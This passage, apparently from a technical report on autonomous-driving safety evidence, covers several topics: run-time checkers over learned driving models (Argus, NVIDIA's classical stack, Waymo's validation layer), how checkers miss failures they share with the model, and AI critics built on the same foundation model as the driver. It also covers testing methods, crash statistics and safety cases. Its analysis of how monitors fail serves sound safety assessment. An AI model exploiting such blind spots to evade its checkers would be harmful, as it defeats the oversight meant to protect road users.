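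The checker also can't prevent a collision with an object it hasn't detected. If a dark tyre lies on an unlit road and neither the model nor the checker detects it, the checker compares the path with an empty road and approves the path. Radar or lidar might reveal the tyre, but a second program that uses the same camera images may well miss it too. UniAD, a research driving model, adjusts its trajectories to avoid space it predicts will be occupied, but in tests by Wang and colleagues it still had more than ten collisions per kilometre. Some of those collisions probably had other causes, but checking a path against the model's own perception isn't enough.

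Even a working checker has little time to act. A car at 17 mph needs 3.6 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 6 m ahead, the car has about 0.3 s to detect the person, reject the trajectory and start braking. If the pedestrian steps out 3 m ahead, braking can't prevent contact, and swerving may put the car in front of oncoming traffic. A checker that can only accept or reject would then reject every trajectory. It needs to rank bad options, for example by impact speed, which makes it more like a planner and harder to verify.

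Finally, the checker's reaction can cause a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 mph with a lorry 20 m behind it at the same speed. The lorry driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the checker makes the car brake at 8 m/s², the lorry hits it at a closing speed of about 28 mph. The lorry would have to be at least 41 m behind to avoid the collision. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the 20 m gap shrinks by less than 4 m. Hard braking may still be the right choice for a child in the road, but not for a plastic bag, so false alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

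### A rule and physics check: Argus

Argus, Wang and colleagues' system, checks each trajectory with fixed rules and simple physics. A separate neural network first turns camera images into a map of the surroundings. Argus then predicts the next three seconds, assuming that other vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering and that pedestrians keep their speed and direction. It enlarges each road user's outline to allow for errors. By the end of the three seconds, the outlines of other vehicles are up to twice their real size.

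Argus flags a danger if the car's predicted outline overlaps another outline and the collision is not getting further away between checks. It treats red lights and stop signs as virtual obstacles, and it flags a car that has stopped for no valid reason. Argus takes control when most of the last five checks have flagged a collision or a missed stop. It returns control after 20 clean checks in a row, to keep control from switching back and forth.

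While in control, Argus plans a path around stationary obstacles and sets the speed with a standard car-following formula:

*acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]*

*s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v₀* its desired speed, *s* the gap to whatever is ahead and *Δv* the closing speed. The target gap *s\** starts from a minimum *s₀* and grows with both *v* and *Δv*. When *s* falls well below *s\**, the formula produces strong braking.

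Argus sets the maximum acceleration, *a*, to 11 m/s² and the comfortable braking rate, *b*, to 20 m/s², both beyond what an ordinary road car can do. A real car would need lower values and might not gain as much.

Wang and colleagues added Argus to three end-to-end research models in the CARLA simulator. The table shows the results for UniAD on 220 short routes. For the results in the last column, the simulator gave Argus the exact position of everything around the car.

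| | UniAD alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed without a violation | 14% | 40% | 52% |
| Driving score, out of 100 | 45 | 69 | 76 |
| Collisions per km | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Missed stops per km | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

In one scene, a pedestrian came out from behind a parked vehicle at night. UniAD hit the person at about 11 mph, but with Argus the car stopped in time.

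Perfect information eliminated missed stops but left more than a third of the collisions, so better perception alone would not have prevented the remaining collisions. Some people may have moved in ways that the simple predictions didn't cover, or Argus may have taken over too late. The team's formal safety guarantee assumes accurate perception and predictions of motion. Once Argus is driving, the guarantee covers only collisions with things ahead of the car, so it wouldn't cover a collision with the lorry behind.

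The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 150% in the driving score. That average includes 20 long routes, on which UniAD's score rose from 0.5 to 2.1 out of 100 and no model completed a route without a violation. On the short routes alone, the average improvement was 54%.

About 36% of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary, and about 6% of the violations happened without a takeover beforehand. When the team enlarged the outlines further in a test on ten routes, unnecessary takeovers rose from 33% to 57% of takeovers, and successful routes fell from 60% to 20% of routes.

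The check took 365 ms with camera perception but 4 ms with perfect information, so nearly all the time went into building the map. Argus takes over for a collision only after at least four checks have flagged one. If a real car ran four checks one after another at 365 ms each, they would take about 1.5 s, and at 17 mph the car would travel 11 m in that time. Faster hardware would shorten the delay. The models in this study also drove far worse than commercial systems, so they made many mistakes that were easy for Argus to catch.

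### Two driving stacks: NVIDIA

NVIDIA's cars run two complete driving systems in parallel, an end-to-end model and what NVIDIA calls the classical stack. NVIDIA describes the classical stack as a safety-certified perception and planning stack. Because it has its own perception, it can detect a pedestrian the model missed. *For Robotaxis, Safety Must Be Built In, Not Bolted On*, an NVIDIA article reposted by Self Driving Cars 360, describes the guardrails as rule-based functions with defined limits, including automatic emergency braking.

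The writer Ksenia Se, who rode in a Mercedes with this software, gives the example of a "no right on red" sign. The model may find a gap in traffic and propose a turn, but the classical stack enforces the rule and blocks the turn. Xinzhou Wu, NVIDIA's head of automotive, says in The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) that software in the car compares the two stacks' trajectories at every frame.

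Two NVIDIA managers describe the next step differently. Ralf Herrtwich told the industry newsletter DVN (2026) that the classical stack filters the model's trajectories. It can check whether a path is safe even if it would never have produced that path. At the September 2026 event covered by 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, Matt Cragun instead described an arbitration layer that evaluates a trajectory from each stack and selects one.

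With a filter, the car follows the model unless its path is unsafe, whereas an arbitration layer has to compare two paths, perhaps one that passes a cyclist and one that waits behind. It could pick the wrong path even when one of the stacks was right. Constellation Research (2026) lists a "policy and safety evaluator" separately from NVIDIA's classical software. If this evaluator chooses between the paths, it needs its own safety evidence. It also needs a rule against constant switching, like the 20 clean checks in Argus, or the car could start to pass the cyclist, brake and start again.

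Herrtwich estimated that the filter rejects perhaps 2% of what the model proposes, and expected this to fall to 0.2% after a few more versions. He did not say what he was counting. If he meant trajectories and the model produces ten a second, the filter now rejects one every five seconds on average, and at 0.2% it would reject one every 50 seconds. If he meant traffic situations, rejections are much rarer.

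Neither percentage measures how many unsafe trajectories get through. The rejection rate could fall because the model has improved or because the classical stack has become worse at catching the model's mistakes. As with a planner and its hints, only tests with deliberately unsafe trajectories can distinguish between these explanations.

The classical stack is also usually slower. According to The Verge's interview, such a stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds, while NVIDIA keeps its model within 100 ms. If the classical stack takes 300 ms, its picture of the street is about 200 ms older than the model's. It can predict how people will have moved in the meantime, but it may not yet have detected that a child has just started to run.

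NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on Alpamayo independent, and NVIDIA describes the modular stack behind them as "diverse". Low sun or heavy rain can still affect both stacks if they depend on the same sensors, even though their software uses very different methods. For its Level 4 design, NVIDIA plans more kinds of sensor and two onboard computers. The Mercedes that Se rode in had no lidar, but it still has a driver who can step in. It sometimes hesitated or braked for no clear reason, and Se does not report which stack was responsible.

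### A learned checker: Waymo

Waymo's validation layer may be no simpler than what it checks. Waymo describes it as a separate, AI-based system that tests every proposed trajectory against the limits of physics and traffic law, using reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI. The layer blocks any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

A learned checker can handle dangers that are hard to put into rules. A fixed rule would have to list every time and place where the legal speed is too fast, such as a school street when classes end, while a trained network could estimate how likely a child is to appear. But the network's estimates need the same kind of evidence as the driving model's output. If Waymo trained both on recordings from the same fleet, both may have had few examples of the same rare events.

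Waymo doesn't explain whether the learned part can overrule the rules or only reject additional paths. If it can overrule them, its mistakes can put the car on a dangerous path. Otherwise, its mistakes cause unnecessary braking but never let through a path that the rules forbid.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the driving model. If it relies on the model's list of objects, it can't catch a pedestrian the model missed, whereas a layer that processes lidar data itself could. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer misses an unsafe trajectory or blocks a safe one, so outsiders can't estimate how much protection it adds.

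### When the model and the checker fail together

The basic calculation is simple:

*unsafe outcomes = unsafe proposals × share that the checker misses*

Suppose a model proposes one unsafe trajectory every 10,000 miles, and the checker misses one in 10,000 of them. If the two fail independently, one unsafe trajectory gets past the checker every 100 million miles.

Now suppose 1% of the unsafe proposals come from a blind spot that the model and the checker share, such as pedestrians hidden by low sun. The checker misses all of these, and still misses one in 10,000 of the rest. The total share it misses is

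*0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101*

which gives about one unsafe outcome per million miles, a hundred times worse than before.

| Unsafe proposals from a shared blind spot | Miles per unsafe outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million |
| 0.01% | 50 million |
| 0.1% | 9 million |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 |

Once the shared blind spot reaches 1%, improving the checker elsewhere makes little difference. Even a checker that caught every unsafe trajectory outside the blind spot would still allow one unsafe outcome per million miles. Halving either the blind spot or the rate at which the model proposes unsafe trajectories would double the distance between unsafe outcomes.

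Evidence from ordinary software suggests that shared failures are common. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on one million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

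A neural network and a rule-based stack differ more than those 27 programs did, so they may share fewer weaknesses. But they drive in the same weather, often with the same sensors, and a company that overlooks a type of hazard may leave it out of both the training data and the rules.

Measuring the overlap between model and checker failures on the road is slow. If the model makes one unsafe proposal every 10,000 miles, a fleet has to drive 100 million miles to collect 10,000 of them. Giving the checker deliberately unsafe trajectories produces results much faster, but a path aimed at a clearly visible pedestrian tests only the easy case. The most useful tests replay scenes in which the model itself proposed something unsafe, because they show whether the checker fails for the same reason.

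The miss rate in the example is also optimistic compared with published research. Argus didn't intervene before about 6% of violations. With the same model, that would mean an unsafe outcome about every 170,000 miles. Even that rate would require every intervention to work, and in the Argus tests many collisions happened despite an intervention.

### Stopping as the fallback

If no acceptable trajectory remains and no driver is supervising, the car must stop on its own. NVIDIA's safety report requires it to keep operating safely until it has stopped. In The Verge's interview, Wu says that a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe place and pull over even after losing a sensor.

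Stopping in the lane needs little perception, but other vehicles may hit the stationary car. Pulling over is usually safer, but the system has to do more. Slowing to a stop from 50 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 11 seconds and 125 m. Throughout, the car has to track the traffic beside it, the edge of the road and anyone standing there. If the car is pulling over because its cameras have failed, it needs other sensors to do this.

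A whole fleet can also stop at once. Hawkins mentions that Waymo robotaxis blocked intersections during a power cut in San Francisco. NVIDIA recreates the blackout in simulation and trains its system to respond without blocking intersections. It is unclear whether run-time checkers played a part in the incident, but it shows that a single cause can stop many cars where they block other traffic, including ambulances. Developers should therefore count stops in dangerous or obstructive places as failures of the fallback, even when nobody gets hurt.

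### What a checker adds when the model is a component

When a foundation model is only a component, the planner already filters the model's output. A run-time checker then tests the planner's trajectory, so it can catch the planner's own mistakes as well as harm caused by a wrong hint from the model. A separate check can help even when the system doesn't use an end-to-end model. Wang and colleagues also added Argus to Apollo, a modular driving system with a conventional planner, and Apollo's driving score on the short routes rose from 37 to 61.

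The checker is much less useful when the model wrongly reports that the car has permission to do something, such as when a VLM misreads a police officer's wave as permission to pass a red light. If the junction looks empty, the path passes a collision check. A rule against passing red lights would stop the car, but it would also stop the car when the officer really is waving it through.

Engineers could let the VLM's report suspend the rule, but then the rule would no longer protect against the VLM's mistakes. They could instead require confirmation from a remote worker, but the car would then sometimes wait at the light after an officer had waved it on.

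## Test and road evidence

Engineers have to measure how often a planner acts on a wrong hint or a checker approves a dangerous path. They can test on recorded drives, in simulation, on a track, on public roads with a person supervising, and finally on public roads with no driver. A test that gives strong evidence about a component may give little about a core controller, mainly because a controller's output changes what happens next.

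### Recorded drives

In an open-loop test, engineers play a recorded drive to the model and compare its output with labels or with what the human driver did. The model's output does not change the rest of the recording, but this hardly matters for a component that only describes the scene. If a VLM reports whether a police officer is holding traffic back, its answer for that moment is right or wrong regardless of where the car goes next.

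A core controller's steering changes what the cameras see next, so a recorded drive soon stops matching what the car would have encountered. Suppose a model steers slightly too far right, enough to move the car 10 cm sideways every second. In an open-loop test, which uses a recording, the error stays small because each prediction starts again from the human driver's position. On the road the errors add up, and a car with 67 cm to spare on each side leaves its lane in about seven seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes.

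*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Bosch study, compares published scores for seven driving models. UniAD's trajectories were the closest to the recorded ones, with an average error of 0.73 m, but its driving score in closed-loop simulation was the second lowest, at 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, 65.9, with an average error of 0.92 m. If smaller errors reliably meant better driving, the rank correlation between error and driving score would be close to −1. The team reports −0.36, which could easily be chance with seven models, and the figures in the paper's table give only −0.14.

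Developers can raise an open-loop score, which measures how closely a planner's paths match recorded human ones, without changing how the car drives. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes a hybrid planner that scored better than a simpler one, although both carried out the same manoeuvres. Wang and colleagues report on an experiment in which a small network matched the best open-loop results of its time when given only the car's own speed and acceleration, and no information about the street.

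Better scoring helps. The NAVSIM benchmark still uses recorded traffic, but it checks each trajectory for safety and progress instead of measuring its distance from the human path:

*score = no collision × stays on road × (5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress) / 12*

Colliding or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero. Across eight models, the rank correlation between this score on recordings and closed-loop driving in simulation was 0.90. SafeDrive had the best collision result of the eight but fell from third place on recordings to fifth in simulation. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because the scoring rules they used for these eight models count slow driving separately.

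The closed-loop score isn't a pure measure of safety either. Under the stricter version of its rules, driving too slowly reduces the score by 30%, the same penalty as running a red light. Progress predicted the closed-loop ranking better than collision avoidance did (0.83 against 0.45), partly because the eight models had similar collision results. Anyone using such a score as safety evidence should ask for the collision results separately.

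Tests on recorded driving can still identify bad models. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which used more varied traffic than older benchmarks, the model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in simulation, although different models led the two tests. Earlier work at Waymo, which the Bosch team cites, found that open-loop error tracks closed-loop failures within one family of models as data and computing power grow. This relationship does not hold between families. A company can therefore use recordings to compare versions of one design, but they are a poor way to choose between a modular system and a VLA.

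Even for a component, a good score on recordings is only part of the evidence, because a prediction model can have a low average error and still be wrong about the one pedestrian who steps into the road. *Closing the Loop* (2025) puts learned prediction models inside modular systems and measures how the whole car drives.

### Closed-loop simulation

In closed-loop simulation, the model's decisions change what happens next. For a core controller, this is the first test that shows whether the model can recover from its own mistakes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that most planners entered in the nuPlan competition scored well on recordings, but that scores dropped significantly when the planners controlled the simulated car. For a component, simulation is a safe way to test how the rest of the driving system handles missing, late and deliberately wrong answers from the model.

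For simulator results to hold on real roads, the images have to affect the model as real images would, and the simulated people have to react as real people would. If simulated pedestrians always step back when a car approaches, a car that doesn't yield to them will look safe.

Developers increasingly build simulators from foundation models. Given a text prompt, Waymo's can turn a recorded drive into the same drive at night or in bad weather. It can also produce matching camera and lidar data for events that never happened. Guan and colleagues warn that a model may generate realistic video without being a good planner, or improve planning scores without being a faithful simulator. They add that predictions can become inaccurate in rare situations, which are the ones engineers most need to simulate. One way to check a simulator is to recreate real incidents with the software that was driving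 at the time, and see whether the simulated car does what the real one did.

An AI critic is a model that grades driving. Waymo uses one to examine the millions of miles its cars drive every week, plus tens of billions in simulation. It checks for unsafe or illegal driving and uncomfortable braking. No team of people could watch that much driving, so a critic can find rare mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Its grades count as safety evidence only if engineers know how often it misses mistakes and which kinds.

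#### When driver, simulator and critic share a base model

Waymo builds its driver, simulator and critic from the same foundation model. It uses the simulator and critic to train the driver through reinforcement learning, and the critic to verify fixes before release. A weakness in the foundation model could therefore affect both the driver and its tests. For example, if the model is bad at recognising people with low sun behind them, the driver may miss such a person, the simulator may rarely generate one, and the critic may grade the drive as if the road had been empty.

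Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 bad manoeuvres and the critic flags 950. If the 50 it misses are a random mix, retraining on the flagged ones will reduce them too. But if all 50 involve low sun, they never enter the training data, and the critic's count could fall from 950 to almost zero while those 50 continue.

Only evidence from outside this loop can reveal the problem. People could review a random sample of drives, including drives the critic approved, without seeing its grades. If they find 50 bad manoeuvres and the critic flagged 40 of them, it catches roughly 80%, and engineers can check whether the ten it missed have something in common. A second critic built on an unrelated model would also help. Engineers could also record the simulator's forecast before a release, such as the number of hard stops per 1,000 miles, and compare it with what happens on the road.

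Waymo replies that without a discerning critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". It also points to its validation layer in the car, several complementary evaluation methods, and expert human judgement before each release. A separate critic keeps the driver from grading itself, but the critic can still inherit weaknesses from the foundation model they share. Waymo doesn't disclose how often its human experts disagree with the critic. The strongest part of its answer is its road record, because the model doesn't produce the police reports and injury data, though this evidence arrives only after release.

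School bus violations are one example of outside evidence. Waymo told NHTSA that by November 17, 2025 it had finished updating its cars to stop them from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. The query is not a finding that the update was inadequate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) lists 19 violations from schools in Austin and six from Atlanta. It also includes Waymo's response that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026.

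Outsiders don't know how Waymo tested the update, so they can't conclude from this case that Waymo's critic failed. In at least one later incident, in Austin in January 2026, a remote worker gave a wrong answer, which a simulation of the driving software alone would not reveal.

### A formal guarantee for steering

Any simulation covers only a finite number of situations, whereas formal verification calculates limits on a network's output for every input in a defined set. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried this on small networks that use a single camera image to steer a simulated car at a constant 20 mph.

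They first worked out how much steering error the car can tolerate. The car has 0.67 m to spare on each side of its lane. At speed *v*, a constant steering error *Δδ* that lasts *T* seconds moves a car with wheelbase *L* sideways by

*y = v²T²Δδ / 2L*

With *T* at 1.85 s, a value the team fitted to simulated drives, an error of about 0.84° uses up the whole 0.67 m.

Next they described bad visibility as a single number. For each point on the road they took a clear image and an image of the same view in fog, and blended them:

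*image(s) = clear + s · (fog − clear)*

The variable *s* runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). Night and low sun are modelled the same way. A method called bound propagation then passes the whole range of *s* through the network layer by layer to compute a range that the steering cannot leave. On one of the two roads, the calculation covered 133 points, with any strength of fog at each. It took a few minutes, whereas testing every combination of only ten strengths per point would require 10¹³³ drives.

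The team compared the calculation's results with simulated drives for 12 combinations of network, road and bad visibility. The calculation and the simulation agreed in ten, and no certified network left its lane. In the other two, the network stayed in its lane but the calculation didn't certify it, because worst-case variation in fog or darkness from point to point could have made the car leave its lane.

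In the calculation, some networks also steered worse in partial fog than in full fog. A network trained only on clear images had its largest error at 41% fog and 60% low sun, but its error at full strength was within the limit. The researchers present these as failures that fall between test cases and are missed. But they haven't run driving tests at the partial strengths, and at full strength the car left its lane even though the calculated error was within the limit. The safety limit applies to the average error over the whole road, so a network may meet it despite a large error on one bend.

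This still falls far short of a guarantee for a commercial core controller. The largest network had about 102,000 neurons, only steered, and didn't have to handle junctions. The method couldn't represent rain. Bigger networks take more computation, and nobody has a formula that covers every way a child might step out from behind a van. For now the method suits a small network with a narrow job better than a VLA with billions of parameters. An assessor would also need access to the network's weights.

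### Test tracks and supervised driving

On a test track, engineers can repeat the hidden-pedestrian scene with a real car and a moving dummy. This measures the real sensors, delays and brakes, which a simulator can only imitate. To test a VLM that reads hand signals, engineers can have a uniformed actor change the signal at a chosen moment, then measure how long the car takes to respond.

Track tests cover few scenes, and each scene needs many runs. If a car fails a scene in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 300 runs, that is 4.9%. So passing all 300 runs shows, with 95% confidence, that the car fails this scene less than 1% of the time. This result does not extend to variations of the scene, such as a pedestrian in different clothes or at dusk.

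Supervised road driving adds variety at a lower risk. Engineers can run a component silently in real traffic, recording its outputs while the planner ignores them. They can do the same with a core controller's trajectories, but this is again an open-loop test, because another driver chooses the path. If the controller drives, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without each intervention, so the quality of the evidence depends on the simulator.

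Waymo argues that nothing can replace miles with no human in the car, because people and simulations may hide problems. The company benefits from this argument because it has more such miles than any competitor, but the point is sound, since only driverless operation tests the complete service, including the fallback and the remote staff.

### How many miles are enough

The calculation for road miles resembles the one for track tests. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is

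*P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)*

This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. RAND, a US research organisation, applied this in 2016 to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

*n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles*

The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths, including those caused by other drivers. A fleet exactly twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles after one death and about 710 million after three. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that puts it at 6.6 billion kilometres for motorways, which have fewer fatal crashes per mile.

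Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers do. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for the areas where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death (all US roads) | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
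| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A lower rate of injury crashes implies that a fleet also causes fewer deaths only if its injury crashes are not much more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes would cause about as many deaths as human drivers if each crash were 5.6 times as likely to kill someone. That could happen if the software avoided minor collisions in city traffic but occasionally failed to detect a stationary lorry while travelling at high speed.

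The formula also assumes that crashes are independent, which is less certain for a fleet than for human drivers. Every car runs the same software, so after years without a crash, one flaw could cause several in the first snowfall, and no amount of driving in dry weather would have revealed it.

#### Safety performance indicators

Engineers can learn faster from the events that precede crashes than from crashes themselves. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. For the claim about pedestrians behind parked vehicles, the indicator could be how often the car passes a parked van too fast to stop within the distance it can see. A car may pass several parked vans per mile, so a fleet can check this claim millions of times before it has a serious crash.

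Indicators for a component should measure its effect on the car as well as its accuracy. For a VLM that reads police gestures, engineers could count how often its answer arrives too late for the car to stop comfortably. A core controller has few internal steps to measure, so its indicators mostly track the car's behaviour, such as how often it brakes hard or how much room it leaves cyclists.

An indicator can mislead if it isn't closely related to harm. A car that brakes gently because it hasn't seen the pedestrian will score well on a hard-braking indicator. Developers need to check that cars with worse indicator values crash more often, and to measure those values independently of the model being assessed.

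### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest driverless record. Tsui put the total at over 170 million miles through December 2025, and by the end of June 2026 it had reached 271.3 million. Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
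| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still very large. Waymo doesn't publish a comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it is based on a national death rate that includes rural roads and motorways.

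Waymo's reduction in serious crashes is larger than its reduction in all injury crashes, so its injury crashes seem to be milder than those of human drivers. That is encouraging for the assumption about deaths. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, fell by only 48%. In some of these, another driver may have run into a Waymo car that braked unexpectedly, but the published totals don't show how many.

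The human benchmark involves several judgements. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day. The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, and cars of all ages. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

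An outside review by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, found a smaller but still large benefit. IIHS examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag reports that this figure covers only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would be expected to have two or three crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially.

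The IIHS comparison leaves out motorways. Electrek, a news site, points out that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. That could be a weakness of the software, or the cars may do more of their driving at night. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore apply to Waymo's current ODD and don't predict how its cars would do in a snowy town or on a country road.

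Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that rarely causes a crash. If a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus without crashing, none of the company's crash rates change. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports another case, a June 2026 recall after several Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A system can have a low crash rate and still have a serious flaw in rare situations, so assessors need to look at investigations as well as rates.

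### Tesla's two records

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. In July 2026 the company announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a person supervising and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" includes every injury crash, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate of 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin. Average human drivers would have a 29% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. The result is therefore compatible with both very safe driving and driving worse than the average person's.

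In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months. That total is misleading on its own because it combines different kinds of driving. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates without the mileage for each kind of driving. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage.

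NHTSA is also auditing how Tesla certified that the Cybercab, a car without ordinary controls, meets federal vehicle standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA is not yet examining how the car drives, so the audit is not evidence for or against the driving model.

Tesla's supervised record is far larger, but it measures the software and the driver together. Tesla says its supervised cars have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The critic Motorhead disputes this in a 2026 newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, using federal crash reports. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, 414 of them off the highway. The off-highway count rose 186% from the year before and the highway count rose 160%, and Motorhead argues that both rose faster than miles driven.

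Part of the increase could come from a change in where people use the software, since the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%. But even if those miles were three times as dangerous as highway miles, the shift would raise the average crash rate by only about 7%. Growth in total mileage therefore matters much more. Judging Tesla's claim or Motorhead's would require crash and mileage data for the same cars, software and roads, and a human benchmark for similar cars and roads. Neither side's headline comparison establishes how well the software would drive without human supervision.

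Federal investigations give more detail about particular failures. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year earlier NHTSA had opened a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility. These reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because drivers and companies don't report every violation.

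It can also be hard to tell whether the software was at fault. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) described the car as reportedly using driver assistance. A month later, Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported investigators' finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed. Anyone counting crashes "with driver assistance" in June would have attributed this one to the wrong cause.

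Investigations can also end in the company's favour. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a four-year investigation because drivers' complaints showed little actual hazard.

### Why the records don't settle the choice of design

Waymo and Tesla differ in sensors, maps, roads, speeds and remote support as well as architecture, and most of Tesla's miles had a human driver. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap in crash rates, so Waymo's lower rates don't prove that its architecture is safer. Waymo's car also contains a foundation model in both roles, so even a perfect crash record wouldn't show whether the driving VLM, the world decoder or the validation layer was responsible. Pooling crashes across software releases makes it even harder to identify each part's effect.

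A fair comparison would put two designs in identical cars, assign the cars at random to the same streets, and give both the same sensors and remote staff. For example, half the fleet could run with the VLM's hints and half without. But at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference would need about 530 million miles for each design, almost four times Waymo's whole record in total. Airbag crashes are rarer, so comparing them would take even longer.

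Safety performance indicators would give an answer sooner if engineers had shown that the indicators predict crashes. A company could also test both designs in thousands of simulated scenes where they should differ most, such as those with burning vehicles or police officers at junctions. If the company built the simulator from the same foundation model as one of the designs, it would first have to show that the test doesn't favour that design.

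## Safety cases and vehicle approval

A safety case connects evidence, such as crash rates and simulation scores, to a claim about a particular car. Without that connection, the evidence doesn't show that the car is safe. Under UN rules voted in June 2026, a safety case is also the main thing a manufacturer has to show an approval authority. The argument has to be different when a foundation model is the core controller rather than a component, even if the claim is the same.

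### The same claim, argued twice

In the earlier example, a car approaches a green light while a police officer holds traffic back for an ambulance. Suppose a car meets such an officer once every 1,000 miles, and the company claims that it drives past the officer at most once in 10,000 encounters, or once every 10 million miles. The table outlines a safety case for two versions of the car.

| Part of the case | A VLM reports the signal and a planner chooses the path | A VLA chooses the path |
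|---|---|---|
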